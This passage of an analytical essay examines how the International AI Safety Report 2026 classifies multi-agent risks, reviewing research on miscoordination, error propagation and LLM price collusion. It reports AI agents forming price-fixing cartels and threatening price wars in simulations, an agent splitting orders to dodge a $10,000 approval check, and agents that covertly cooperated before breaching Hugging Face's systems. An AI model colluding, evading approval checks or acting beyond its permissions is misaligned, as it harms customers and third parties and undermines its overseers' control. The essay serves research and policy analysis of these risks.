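One reasonable defense of the label is that firms presumably also intend their agents to obey the law, even when the instructions don't mention it, so an agent that colludes illegally has failed its user. By this argument, some collusion still counts as a reliability failure. The argument doesn't cover cases where the firms are happy with the arrangement, or where the law allows it because the agents never exchanged a message.

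Miscoordination fits the reliability label much better. When two vans from one company block each other in a lane, the owner wants both to get through. Even if the vans belonged to different companies, both owners would want the same thing, and each agent would have failed to cope with an unfamiliar partner. That resembles what the edition calls out-of-distribution failure, which is failure on unfamiliar or unusual inputs. So the reliability label suits miscoordination and error propagation, suits collusion only in part, and doesn't suit the kind of conflict in the edition's example.

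### Systemic risk, or a class of its own

Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. Harm between agents with different owners clearly depends on deployment, and it has more chances to occur as the number of agents grows. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and a thousand can form 499,500, though most of those pairs will never meet. Bengio and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that the risks may grow as multi-agent systems become more common.

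A second reason to call the risk systemic is that no single developer can prevent the jam on the bridge. If firm A alone holds its vans back, it only waits longer. Similarly, no single employer can prevent a change in the labour market, which is one of the edition's two systemic risks. The other is the effect of AI on people's autonomy.

However, two interacting agents are enough to cause problems. The two pricing programs on Amazon did so without AI being widespread in society, and a literature-review team can pass an error among its members within one office. The term "systemic" suits a market in which thousands of agents set prices, but it overstates the scale of a problem involving two vans.

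The word "systemic" has another drawback, which the edition acknowledges in a footnote. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to refer to general-purpose AI models that pose risks of large-scale harm. That definition depends on the scale of harm, so it could include a disastrous conflict between two agents and exclude ten thousand minor jams. A European official who saw interacting agents listed under "systemic risks" could easily think the label refers to severity.

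A separate class avoids both problems. Bengio and colleagues describe their three categories as a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm. The effect of agents on one another is also a mechanism, and it doesn't require a malicious user, a defective system or wide deployment. A class based on it would overlap with the others, since a malicious instruction that spreads from van to van starts with an attacker. The scheme allows such overlap because its categories are explicitly neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

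The better objection is that a full section written in late 2025 would have consisted largely of laboratory results and forecasts, because there was so little evidence from deployed systems. The report does have a section on loss of control, which is also an uncertain risk, but the writers would have had to explain why interacting agents deserved similar treatment.

A simpler solution, based on the report's own definitions, would be to split the multi-agent risks into two groups. Error propagation and miscoordination within one organisation's system can stay under reliability. Conflict and collusion between agents with different owners could go under systemic risks, with a cross-reference between the two sections. The reliability section already has cross-references to the sections on cyberattacks and safeguards.

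### Later documents from the same circle

No Key Update appears to have followed the second edition, so its February 2026 wording appears to be the latest in the series. On a page last revised on 1 June 2026, the Australian government still describes the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) as the second of two. Some people who worked on the report have since covered interacting agents in other documents, which classify the risk differently.

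One of these came from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (21 September 2026) announced a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio attributes the incident to a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. These are nearly the same as the three factors that the 2026 edition lists for loss of control.

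*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) says that the agents had communicated and collaborated before the attack. If they did so against OpenAI's wishes, the event was also collusion in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense. An investigator who treats the event as loss of control will ask why an agent had such a goal and who could have stopped it, while one who treats it as collusion will ask what the agents achieved together that none would have achieved alone.

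The loss of control category could not cover every failure between agents, though. It requires what the 2026 edition calls a harmful propensity, and the delivery agents on the bridge have none. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries, and this does apply to the delivery agents. For that reason, the panel thinks AI safety may be becoming a task for countries to take on together, in addition to each company's own governance.

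#### The Singapore Consensus

Bengio also sits on the fourteen-member steering committee behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that came out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026) present the agenda, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, as a complement to the International AI Safety Report. A companion text sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, the sixth of which is "multi-agent stability".

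Unlike the reliability label, the definition of that principle specifies that failures can emerge from the interactions themselves, through coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades, "rather than from any individual agent or external compromise". Casper and Mindermann conclude that measures for single agents cannot fully capture such failures. They advise companies that deploy agents to test how the agents behave together, even if each has passed a safety evaluation alone. In the bridge example, this would mean running a pilot with both firms' vans.

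The principle takes up about three pages, several times the space it gets in the 2026 edition, and much of that describes measures already in use or available. Anthropic's framework for managed agents limits how far agents can delegate and how many can run in one session. Tencent Cloud runs each agent on its own operating system kernel, so a failure in one cannot bring down others on the same machine. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security non-profit, recommends setting a limit in advance on how far the damage from one fault can spread.

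These barriers help stop errors from spreading, but they require an operator with authority over all the agents, so they would do little for two rival firms. Casper and Mindermann also cite a Google DeepMind framework that is closer to that case. It covers congestion that overwhelms a shared resource, and agents whose behaviour becomes synchronised without explicit communication. The bridge and the divided districts are small examples of these two problems. Casper and Mindermann report no tested remedy for either, and they describe multi-agent systems as an area of continuing research. Citing Hammond and colleagues, they add that commercial sensitivities can make it harder for companies to test their agents against one another.

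Collusion is a minor topic in the Singapore text, as it is in the 2026 edition. The definition of the principle does not include it, and it appears mainly in a summary of Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes. The resemblance is not surprising, since Stephen Casper was in the 2026 edition's writing group and Sören Mindermann advised its Chair during the planning phase. These ties make the Singapore text weak evidence that outsiders had reached the same view of the risk. It more strongly suggests that people close to the Report will give interacting agents their own heading when they organize material by what developers should do rather than by type of harm.

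#### The Australian report

The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, published on 10 August 2026, from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute that had also reviewed the 2026 edition. *Risks and controls* starts from the premise that a system of individually safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe and reliable. According to the government's summary, it concludes that nobody can identify multi-agent failures by examining agents one at a time.

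The Gradient Institute distinguishes four types of failure. Miscoordination occurs between cooperating agents, for example when one misreads another's message. Propagation covers the spread of errors, false beliefs, private data or malicious instructions. Strategic failures, which include conflict and collusion, arise when the agents' owners want different things. Infrastructure failures affect what the agents share, such as a marketplace, an identity system or a limited resource. Unlike the Report, this classification gives conflict and collusion equal prominence.

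The report's example of propagation is a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a list of contacts and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it. People repeatedly told the agents that there had never been a list, but failed to convince them.

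The reliability label is not wrong, since a single hallucination started this, but it leaves out most of what happened. The later agents drew a plausible inference from a file another agent had made, because an empty file with a specific name is fairly good evidence of a lost list. The Gradient Institute adds that agents running on the same model share blind spots, which makes them worse at catching one another's errors.

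Its more original contribution is to sort multi-agent settings into three tiers by who controls the agents. In the first tier, one organisation controls all the agents and can inspect or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and an owner may not know whose agent theirs is dealing with. There, one malicious agent could pose as many agents and vouch for itself under different names. Each later tier also has the risk factors of the earlier ones.

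This division shows where to split the Report's classification. The literature-review team belongs to the first tier, and reliability is a sensible heading for it because one organisation can fix whatever goes wrong. The two delivery firms belong to the second tier if they have agreed on rules for the bridge, and to the third if they have not. For the second tier, the Gradient Institute proposes that participants share monitoring data and install circuit breakers, which would halt activity when, for example, prices start to move together. Section 2.2.1 recommends monitoring but does not propose the kind of agreement that would make it possible between rivals.

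The Australian text describes possible failures and controls, but the summary doesn't estimate how often the failures happen. The text is also inconsistent about how new they are. One heading refers to "an entirely new set of risks", while an earlier passage says that none of the failure modes is entirely new and that agents make them faster, larger and harder for people to catch. The earlier passage is more plausible, because the Gradient Institute compares strategic failures to bad-faith bargaining, tacit collusion and the overuse of common resources among people. That passage also weakens the 2026 edition's reason for setting older research aside.

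Control does not settle how to classify every failure. If firm A's false report of a closed bridge reaches firm B's vans, an ordinary mistake has spread from one organisation to another. Firm A could have prevented it with a better agent, and firm B could have limited it by checking A's report. Under the Report's scheme, that failure would belong in both sections.

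## Miscoordination: failures among agents with a shared goal

Miscoordination is easiest to see when two delivery vans owned by the same company meet head-on in a narrow lane, since the company wants both to get through. The table gives each van's delay in minutes, using invented figures.

| | Van 2 pulls left | Van 2 pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| Van 1 pulls left | 1, 1 | 6, 6 |
| Van 1 pulls right | 6, 6 | 1, 1 |

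Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two good outcomes, and in each, a van that changed sides alone would increase its own delay. The table shows the two outcomes as equally good, so even a very capable agent can't work out the right move without knowing what the other van will do. If each agent tosses a coin, they block each other half the time and the average delay is 3.5 minutes. If each pulls left nine times out of ten, they block each other in 18 per cent of meetings (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the average delay falls to 1.9 minutes.

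A rule that both vans always pull left would prevent every blockage and cut the average delay to 1 minute. Nobody would have to enforce it, because neither van gains by breaking it. That is the main difference from the crowded bridge, where each firm saves five minutes by breaking any agreement to spread its vans.

A shared goal doesn't guarantee that agents settle on the best rule, though. Suppose the right-hand verge is muddy, so each van loses three minutes when both pull right. If both are in the habit of pulling right, a van that switches alone loses six minutes instead of three. The habit can therefore persist even though pulling left together would save each van two minutes.

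*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a guide from the Gradient Institute, describes a business example of miscoordination. A retailer's sales agent predicts a 300 per cent surge in demand for old games consoles. The inventory agent orders enough stock to meet that demand at current prices, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250 per cent. Either response might have been sensible on its own, but together they fill the warehouses with consoles that nobody buys.

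Agents that work for the same owner can still have different goals. In another of their scenarios, a retailer rewards one agent for keeping products available and another for keeping little money tied up in stock. When the second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. This is conflict by Hammond and colleagues' definition.

### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that coincide

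Error propagation begins with a mistake that other agents adopt, unlike the example of the vans in the lane, where neither van acts on false information. In a supply-chain scenario from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent reorganises the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks and extra warehouse space. The damage is so large because the agents coordinate very well, and they would have wasted less money if they had ignored one another.

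The scenario also clarifies the claim in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that errors can amplify as well as propagate. The false number stays at 105,000, but its cost grows with each agent that acts on it. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring this growth by planting the misread figure in a simulation and adding up the resulting costs, but they do not report having done so.

Agents' failures can be correlated even if the agents never communicate. Suppose a company has three agents check each delivery address, and each misses 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that an error gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If they run on the same model and always miss the same errors, 10 per cent get through, and the second and third agents add nothing.

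Real checkers probably fall in between. Suppose the three act as a single checker on one error in five and independently on the rest. Then the share of errors that gets through is 0.2 × 10 per cent plus 0.8 × 0.1 per cent, or about 2.1 per cent. This modest overlap lets through about twenty times as many errors as fully independent checkers would. Adding more copies of the same checker can't bring the figure below 2 per cent, so adding one checker with different blind spots may help more than adding ten copies.

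Reid and colleagues call this problem monoculture collapse, which they distinguish from conformity bias, in which agents talk one another into an error. Both can produce the same 10 per cent, but they need different remedies. If the second and third checkers can see the first one's verdict and defer to it, everything the first misses gets through, even if the three run on very different models. Hiding the verdicts would solve that problem but would not help if the three checkers were identical. Adding a second model would not help much if its agent just agreed with the first.

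Their guide relies mostly on reasoning, and its scenarios are invented. They cite experiments by others for some mechanisms, such as Estornell and Liu (2024), in which debates among similar models converged on the majority view. Other mechanisms are plausible, but they give no rates for them. One example is their claim that an agent typically accepts a colleague's flawed output without question. To estimate the failure rate in deployment, they propose multiplying the rate from a simulation by a safety factor. With a factor of five, for example, a simulated rate of 2 per cent becomes 10 per cent. But they leave the choice of factor to the practitioner, and nobody can calibrate it without data from deployed systems.

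Some later experiments show these mechanisms. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes case studies in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. In one, agents that criticised one another's views abandoned a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Each is a single case, so neither shows how often the failure happens.

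### What goes wrong in teams of agents

The best source on how often these failures occur is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which uses a large collection of task records from seven systems built on large language models (LLMs). The systems include ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents play roles in a software company, and Magentic-One, a general assistant. The researchers gave the systems benchmark tasks, such as programming and mathematics problems, and kept full logs of what the agents wrote and did. They did not include closed commercial systems.

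Six specialists took part in the labelling. They started without a fixed list of failure types and built one from the logs, an approach called grounded theory. Annotators then labelled the same logs separately and refined the definitions where they disagreed. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* derives the taxonomy from 150 logs and applies it to more than 1,600. A language model did most of this later labelling, and its agreement with the human experts was somewhat lower, with a kappa of 0.77.

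The taxonomy has fourteen failure modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each category's share of failures from an earlier version, based on about 200 records. The table compares these shares with those in the larger collection.

| Category | Earlier share | Later share | Modes, with later shares in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 41.8% | 44.2% | Repeating steps 15.7; not knowing when to stop 12.4; disobeying the task 11.8; losing the conversation history 2.8; disobeying a role 1.5 |
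| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2; drifting off the task 7.4; not asking for clarification 6.8; restarting the conversation 2.2; ignoring another agent 1.9; withholding information 0.9 |
| Verification | 21.3% | 23.5% | Checking wrongly 9.1; checking too little or not at all 8.2; stopping too early 6.2 |

These percentages are shares of all the failures the labellers found, not the rates at which systems failed. One record can contain several failures. The failure rates ranged from 41 to 87 per cent depending on the system, but the systems worked on different benchmarks, so ranking them by failure rate would mean little.

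The category "inter-agent misalignment" is too broad to measure the share of failures due to miscoordination. It includes drifting off the task and, as its largest mode, reasoning towards one action and then taking another, both of which an agent could do alone. The rest of the category makes up about 12 per cent of the failures, mostly cases where agents guessed when they should have asked. Wrong and missing checks, which can let one agent's mistake reach the final result, make up 17 per cent. The records therefore contain more direct evidence about error propagation than about miscoordination of the kind in the lane example.

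The high failure rates don't prove that dividing the work caused the failures either. A single agent might have failed the same tasks, and Cemri and colleagues note that teams often gain little over single agents on popular benchmarks. A small experiment of theirs gives better evidence. They kept ChatDev's model and changed only its role instructions and the arrangement of its agents, and the success rate rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. Organisation therefore mattered, though the improved system still failed on most tasks.

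### Which agent caused the failure

A developer repairing a system or a court deciding on liability would need to know what went wrong in the given case, not just which types of failure are common. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find the cause from the logs. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems. These were Magentic-One and 126 systems that a program had generated, each for a particular question. The questions came from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of realistic tasks for AI assistants.

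They call an agent's mistake a decisive error if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent taken a correct action at that step and the later steps adjusted to it. When a run contains several decisive errors, they treat the earliest as the cause.

Three human experts spent about 84 hours in total applying this definition, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o attempt the same task in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error.

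| Method | Found the right agent | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The figures are averages across the two kinds of system and across tests with and without the correct answer to the question. Naming the agent works about half the time, but even the best method for finding the step is barely better than guessing. Reading the whole log at once works best for naming the agent but is worse than random guessing for finding the step. In the longest logs, which have 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

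OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did better than GPT-4o at finding steps in Magentic-One's logs but worse at naming the agent when it read the whole log. Both models are now far behind the best available, so the percentages are probably out of date. A better model doesn't remove every obstacle. *POIROT* (2026) notes that judging such failures takes deep knowledge of the system's field, such as medicine, which makes it hard to build one judge for all systems.

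The methods were more useful for finding patterns. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but it would be much less useful to someone claiming damages for a particular failure. Zhang and colleagues had therefore already measured the difficulty of tracing failures, which the 2026 edition mentions in its remarks on liability.

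The study's definition has a limitation that more accurate models would not fix. It works well for the misread sales chart, because correcting the first reading prevents the later errors. But when two vans pull to opposite sides of a lane, changing either van's move would let both through. If one van moved first, choosing the earliest error blames that van, although its move became a problem only when the other van responded badly. If both moved at the same moment, the definition doesn't apply, since it assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time. The study is therefore a good test of tracing propagated errors but provides little evidence about miscoordination in the strict sense.

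### Whether such teams are multi-agent systems at all

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the work on teams of language models borrows the term "multi-agent system" from an older field without keeping its meaning. In that field, agents are autonomous, act at their own pace in a shared environment, and can compete or negotiate as well as help each other. In many current systems, models take turns, and a central program decides which one runs next and passes it the previous model's text. Other systems amount to taking a majority vote among several answers. Developers have also trained the underlying models to respond to users rather than to deal with other agents.

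On this view, a team like ChatDev is closer to one program split into roles than to a group of interacting agents. Among other evidence, La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly model or discuss agents acting asynchronously (without waiting for turns), in a literature that one reading list puts at over 1,400 articles. They also examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, and only a few define a clear way to measure it.

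If the objection is right, we can learn little from the task records about agents that meet in a market or on a road. A program that decides who acts next also removes the simultaneous choice that makes the lane difficult. A later paper, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), supports this concern. It examines agents that work for different principals and keep their information private. It finds that repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation depend on a shared process, so these failures do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. The three modes make up about 21 per cent of the failures in Cemri and colleagues' larger collection.

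The same comparison reveals problems that fit no category in the earlier taxonomy. An agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs, or may choose a partner because of how that partner's description is worded. Neither problem can occur in ChatDev, because its designers assigned the roles in advance.

The narrower question of terminology has a good answer. Michael Wooldridge, who co-wrote the objection, recalls in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* that the field's original metaphor was a team of experts cooperating on a problem none could solve alone, and that the field only later broadened to all the issues that arise when AI systems interact. A team of agents that writes software together fits the original metaphor quite well, even if it lacks the autonomy that researchers came to expect. The 2026 edition's definition is broader still and easily covers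 it.

For safety, the term matters less than whether testing each part separately would miss the failure. Such testing would miss the failure in the supply-chain scenario, because the purchasing agent responds correctly to the forecast it receives. La Malfa and colleagues also discuss the view that central control is enough to coordinate complex teams. This may be true inside one company, where central control would make some failures easier to prevent, but it cannot help when the agents belong to companies that will not accept a common controller.

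La Malfa and colleagues' use of the data is somewhat inconsistent with their argument that these systems are hardly multi-agent. They cite Cemri and colleagues' figure of 37 per cent for inter-agent misalignment as a sign that language models lack social ability. But if their argument is right, failures in these systems are weak evidence about how models behave towards other agents. And well over a third of the failures in that figure are cases of agents acting against their own reasoning.

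The objection is most convincing as a warning about what the evidence covers. It also challenges the 2026 edition's caution about older research on multi-agent systems, because La Malfa and colleagues consider some of the old solutions directly useful. For example, if one agent sends data before another has finished with the previous batch, the receiver can store the new data or signal the sender to wait, whether or not the agents are language models.

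### Evidence from deployed systems

The 2026 edition states that evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems "remains limited", which was fair for the period it covers, ending before December 2025. Cemri and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used benchmark tasks, Reid and colleagues used invented companies, and the edition's shared-resource example is a case of conflict rather than miscoordination.

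The statement was less helpful as a description of what researchers knew. Benchmarks had produced considerable evidence, but the section on reliability contains no figures from it. Policymakers would have had something more definite if the section had said that seven open-source systems failed on between 41 and 87 per cent of their tasks, or that a language model could find the decisive step in only one case in seven. Such figures would also have been consistent with the rest of the section, where Bengio and colleagues report a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions.

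Since then, evidence from deployment has grown, though mostly about other failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* refers to a catalogue of 63 documented incidents from production deployments. The agents used too many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge), ran in endless loops, exhausted their budgets or retried without limit. A single agent can fail in all of these ways, so the catalogue is only weak evidence about interaction between agents. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of successful runs.

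*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* also mentions studies of deployed databases that are closer to miscoordination. The problems include write conflicts, in which two processes change the same record, and stale reads, in which one process acts on data that another has already replaced. Programmers have dealt with these problems in ordinary software for decades. The reappearance of these problems suggests that La Malfa and colleagues are right that older research is valuable, at least for agents that share data.

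Other new evidence comes from experiments. In the public experiment that the Gradient Institute describes, agents kept trying to recover a contact list that had never existed, and the mistake spread despite repeated human correction. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues compared teams with single agents using the same prompts, tools and computing budget. As the title indicates, a sufficiently capable model may no longer gain from working in a team. If that holds widely, companies could avoid some failures by giving the whole task to one agent, but not when the other agent belongs to a supplier or a competitor.

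"Limited" is therefore still a fair description of the evidence on miscoordination in deployed systems, particularly between agents with different owners. It now understates the experimental evidence on errors spreading within one company's team of agents, although failure rates from everyday use are still missing. Companies that run such teams could provide these rates by publishing how many tasks their agents attempted and how many failed because of a handover between agents.

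## Collusion: cooperation between agents that harms others

Colluding agents work together well, unlike agents that miscoordinate, but they do so at other people's expense. In the earlier example, two delivery firms' agents kept to separate halves of the city, and shopkeepers paid more.

### Agreement, tacit coordination and wanted cooperation

The agents could have arrived at that division in two ways. Firm A's agent might have made an explicit agreement by writing to firm B's agent and proposing it. Or A's agent might have noticed that whenever it cut prices in the south, B's agent cut them in the north a day later, and so stopped competing there. Economists call this tacit coordination. The shopkeepers pay the same in both cases, but an investigator who searches for messages will find evidence only in the first.

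Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, consider collusion that pricing software learns without instructions to be the hardest kind to regulate. They borrow a deliberately broad definition, under which algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes, such as prices above the competitive level, that no human designed them to produce. The definition is based only on results, so it includes two agents that would each charge high prices whatever the other did. Hammond and colleagues' definition would exclude that pair because it requires cooperation.

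Some cooperation between competitors is welcome. If the two delivery agents tell each other which streets are closed, both firms deliver sooner and no shopkeeper pays more. But if they share next week's prices, each can match the other before a customer has compared the offers. A ban on messages between rival agents would stop both exchanges but not tacit coordination.

### How collusion can last without an agreement

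Each firm could gain, at least briefly, by breaking the division. Suppose each earns a profit of 10 a week while both keep to their own half of the city. A firm that undercuts its rival in the other half earns 16 in the first week. The rival then cuts its own prices for good, and each firm earns 4 a week from the second week on.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the firm cares about later weeks. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A profit of 1 next week is worth δ today, a profit of 1 the week after is worth δ², and so on. Continued collusion is therefore worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 16 now and 4 in every later week, or 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Collusion is at least as profitable if

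10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 16 − 12δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Dividing the gain from undercutting by the difference between the best week and a week of punishment gives the same answer, (16 − 10)/(16 − 4) = 0.5.

| Discount factor | Value of continued collusion | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 22 |
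| 0.9 | 100 | 52 |

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this condition for two sellers. Both sellers have to meet it, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement. The threshold also rises with the price the sellers try to hold, because a higher price leaves more to gain by undercutting it. Two fairly impatient sellers might therefore sustain a small overcharge but not a monopoly price.

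The condition gets harder to meet if a firm can cut prices unnoticed. If the rival detects a cut with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + ρ) for the profits above. The threshold is 0.5 if the rival always notices, 0.67 if it notices half the time and 0.91 if it notices one time in ten. Software that monitors competitors' prices around the clock could therefore help collusion last even if it is no more capable than a human manager.

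Most real firms are patient enough to meet this condition. A firm that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year and sets prices weekly has a weekly discount factor of about 0.998. But the condition only shows that collusion could last once it exists. Always charging the competitive price is also stable, because neither firm gains by raising its price alone. The algebra doesn't show how agents that can't talk would get from the competitive price to the collusive one, so researchers have had to find out by experiment.

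### What researchers had tested by late 2025

The 2026 edition says that empirical evidence on collusion "remains limited", and the only source it cites for this is Hammond and colleagues, which is a survey and not a pricing experiment. That survey cites a paper by Fish and colleagues, who finished a first version in January 2024, almost two years before the edition's cut-off.

Fish and colleagues had two agents, both running OpenAI's GPT-4, sell competing products for 300 rounds. In each round both agents set a price, then learned the other's price and their own sales and profit. Each agent could see this information for the last 100 rounds, along with its production cost, a price ceiling and the notes it had written to itself. It did not know how demand depended on price, and it could not send messages. The researchers did not tell it that its rival was a computer program. They instructed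 it to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that profit was the goal. The second added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Production cost 1 per unit. Competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. Under the second version, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about 15 per cent above the competitive level. Under the first version, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

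A merchant could easily write either version without any thought of collusion. The second version also gave the agents no new information. Agents with the first version answered yes all 20 times when the researchers asked whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more.

Fish and colleagues looked for signs of reward and punishment, because high prices alone don't show that the agents were responding to each other. Under the first version of the instructions, when a rival's price was a dollar lower in one round, the agent's own price tended to be about 10 cents lower in the next. Under the second version, it tended to be about 2 cents lower. Even the stronger response is far milder than the permanent price cut in the algebra above. If the rival's price stayed a dollar lower, the agent's price would eventually be only about 20 cents lower.

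The agents' notes provide better evidence. The researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. So fear of a price war appears to keep prices up, although the effect is small and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

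When the researchers told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The repeated-game condition could still hold, because an agent can prefer earlier profit and still have a discount factor well above the threshold. Keppo and colleagues instead gave some agents a discount factor of zero, so that only the current round counted, and prices fell to the competitive level.

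The second experiment also predates the cut-off, since the first version of the paper is from September 2025. It used an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested each combination of sellers in ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Price above the two-seller competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
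| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 7% |
| A language model and an older learning program | 2% or 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The older program has two figures, one for when it kept learning during the game and one for when it did not. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ in the ways real firms do. The table mostly supports this conclusion, but it also shows that using models of different sizes provides no protection against collusion. In those runs, the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed.

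The figure for five sellers is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers compare every price with the competitive level for two sellers, about $1.47. With more sellers, competition should push prices lower. Under their demand formula, the competitive price for five sellers is roughly $1.31. The agents charged about 15 per cent more than that, although their prices had not settled by the end of the runs.

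A third experiment, described in *Institutional AI* (2026), resembles the divided city more closely. In 2024, researchers let firms run by language models decide how much of several products to sell. The firms came to specialise in different products, dividing the market without messaging one another.

These results show that the 2026 edition's sentence on collusion understates the research. Its remark about multi-agent failures in general is more defensible because it refers only to deployed systems. The sentence on collusion isn't limited in that way, so a policymaker could easily conclude that hardly anyone had tested for collusion.

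### Price fixing in 2026

The problem persists with better models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2, released two years after the original runs, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, still well above 1.47. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents collude more steadily when software rewrites their instructions to increase profit, and that they continue to do so in markets with different demand.

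In those experiments the agents could communicate only through prices. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which AI models manage competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email one another. In an early 2026 run, according to Futurism, a Claude model formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later model that agreed on prices by message, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent and threatened a price war against anyone who broke the deal. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

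Agreements did not always hold. In a run from the summer of 2026, three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed. If customers always choose the cheapest machine, this cut lowers Sol's profit by one cent per bottle but triples its sales. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that Claude Opus 5, not Sol, finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

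The same condition as before shows what could have kept Sol to the agreed price. With sales split evenly, each of the three agents earns about 22 cents per bottle sold by the group. An agent that undercuts the others earns 64 cents, then nothing if they respond by dropping their prices to cost. The threshold is therefore (64 − 22)/64, or about 0.66. Over a simulated year, an agent that expected permanent retaliation would have had good reason to keep the deal. Sol may have expected its rivals to be slow or forgiving. Messages help agents agree on a price, but they need some other reason to keep to it, such as the threat of retaliation.

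Experimenters can also mistake a model's habit of pricing high for collusion. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) wanted to test whether price collusion survives when one of the sellers is replaced. He tried two simulated markets with GPT-6-Luna and dropped both because fresh agents had no tendency to price competitively. If a new agent charges a high price before it has interacted with other sellers, a high price later proves little about collusion. This is a serious problem for studies that report only price levels. It is less serious for Keppo and colleagues, whose impatient agents ran on the same model as the patient ones and did price competitively.

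### From simulated markets to real ones

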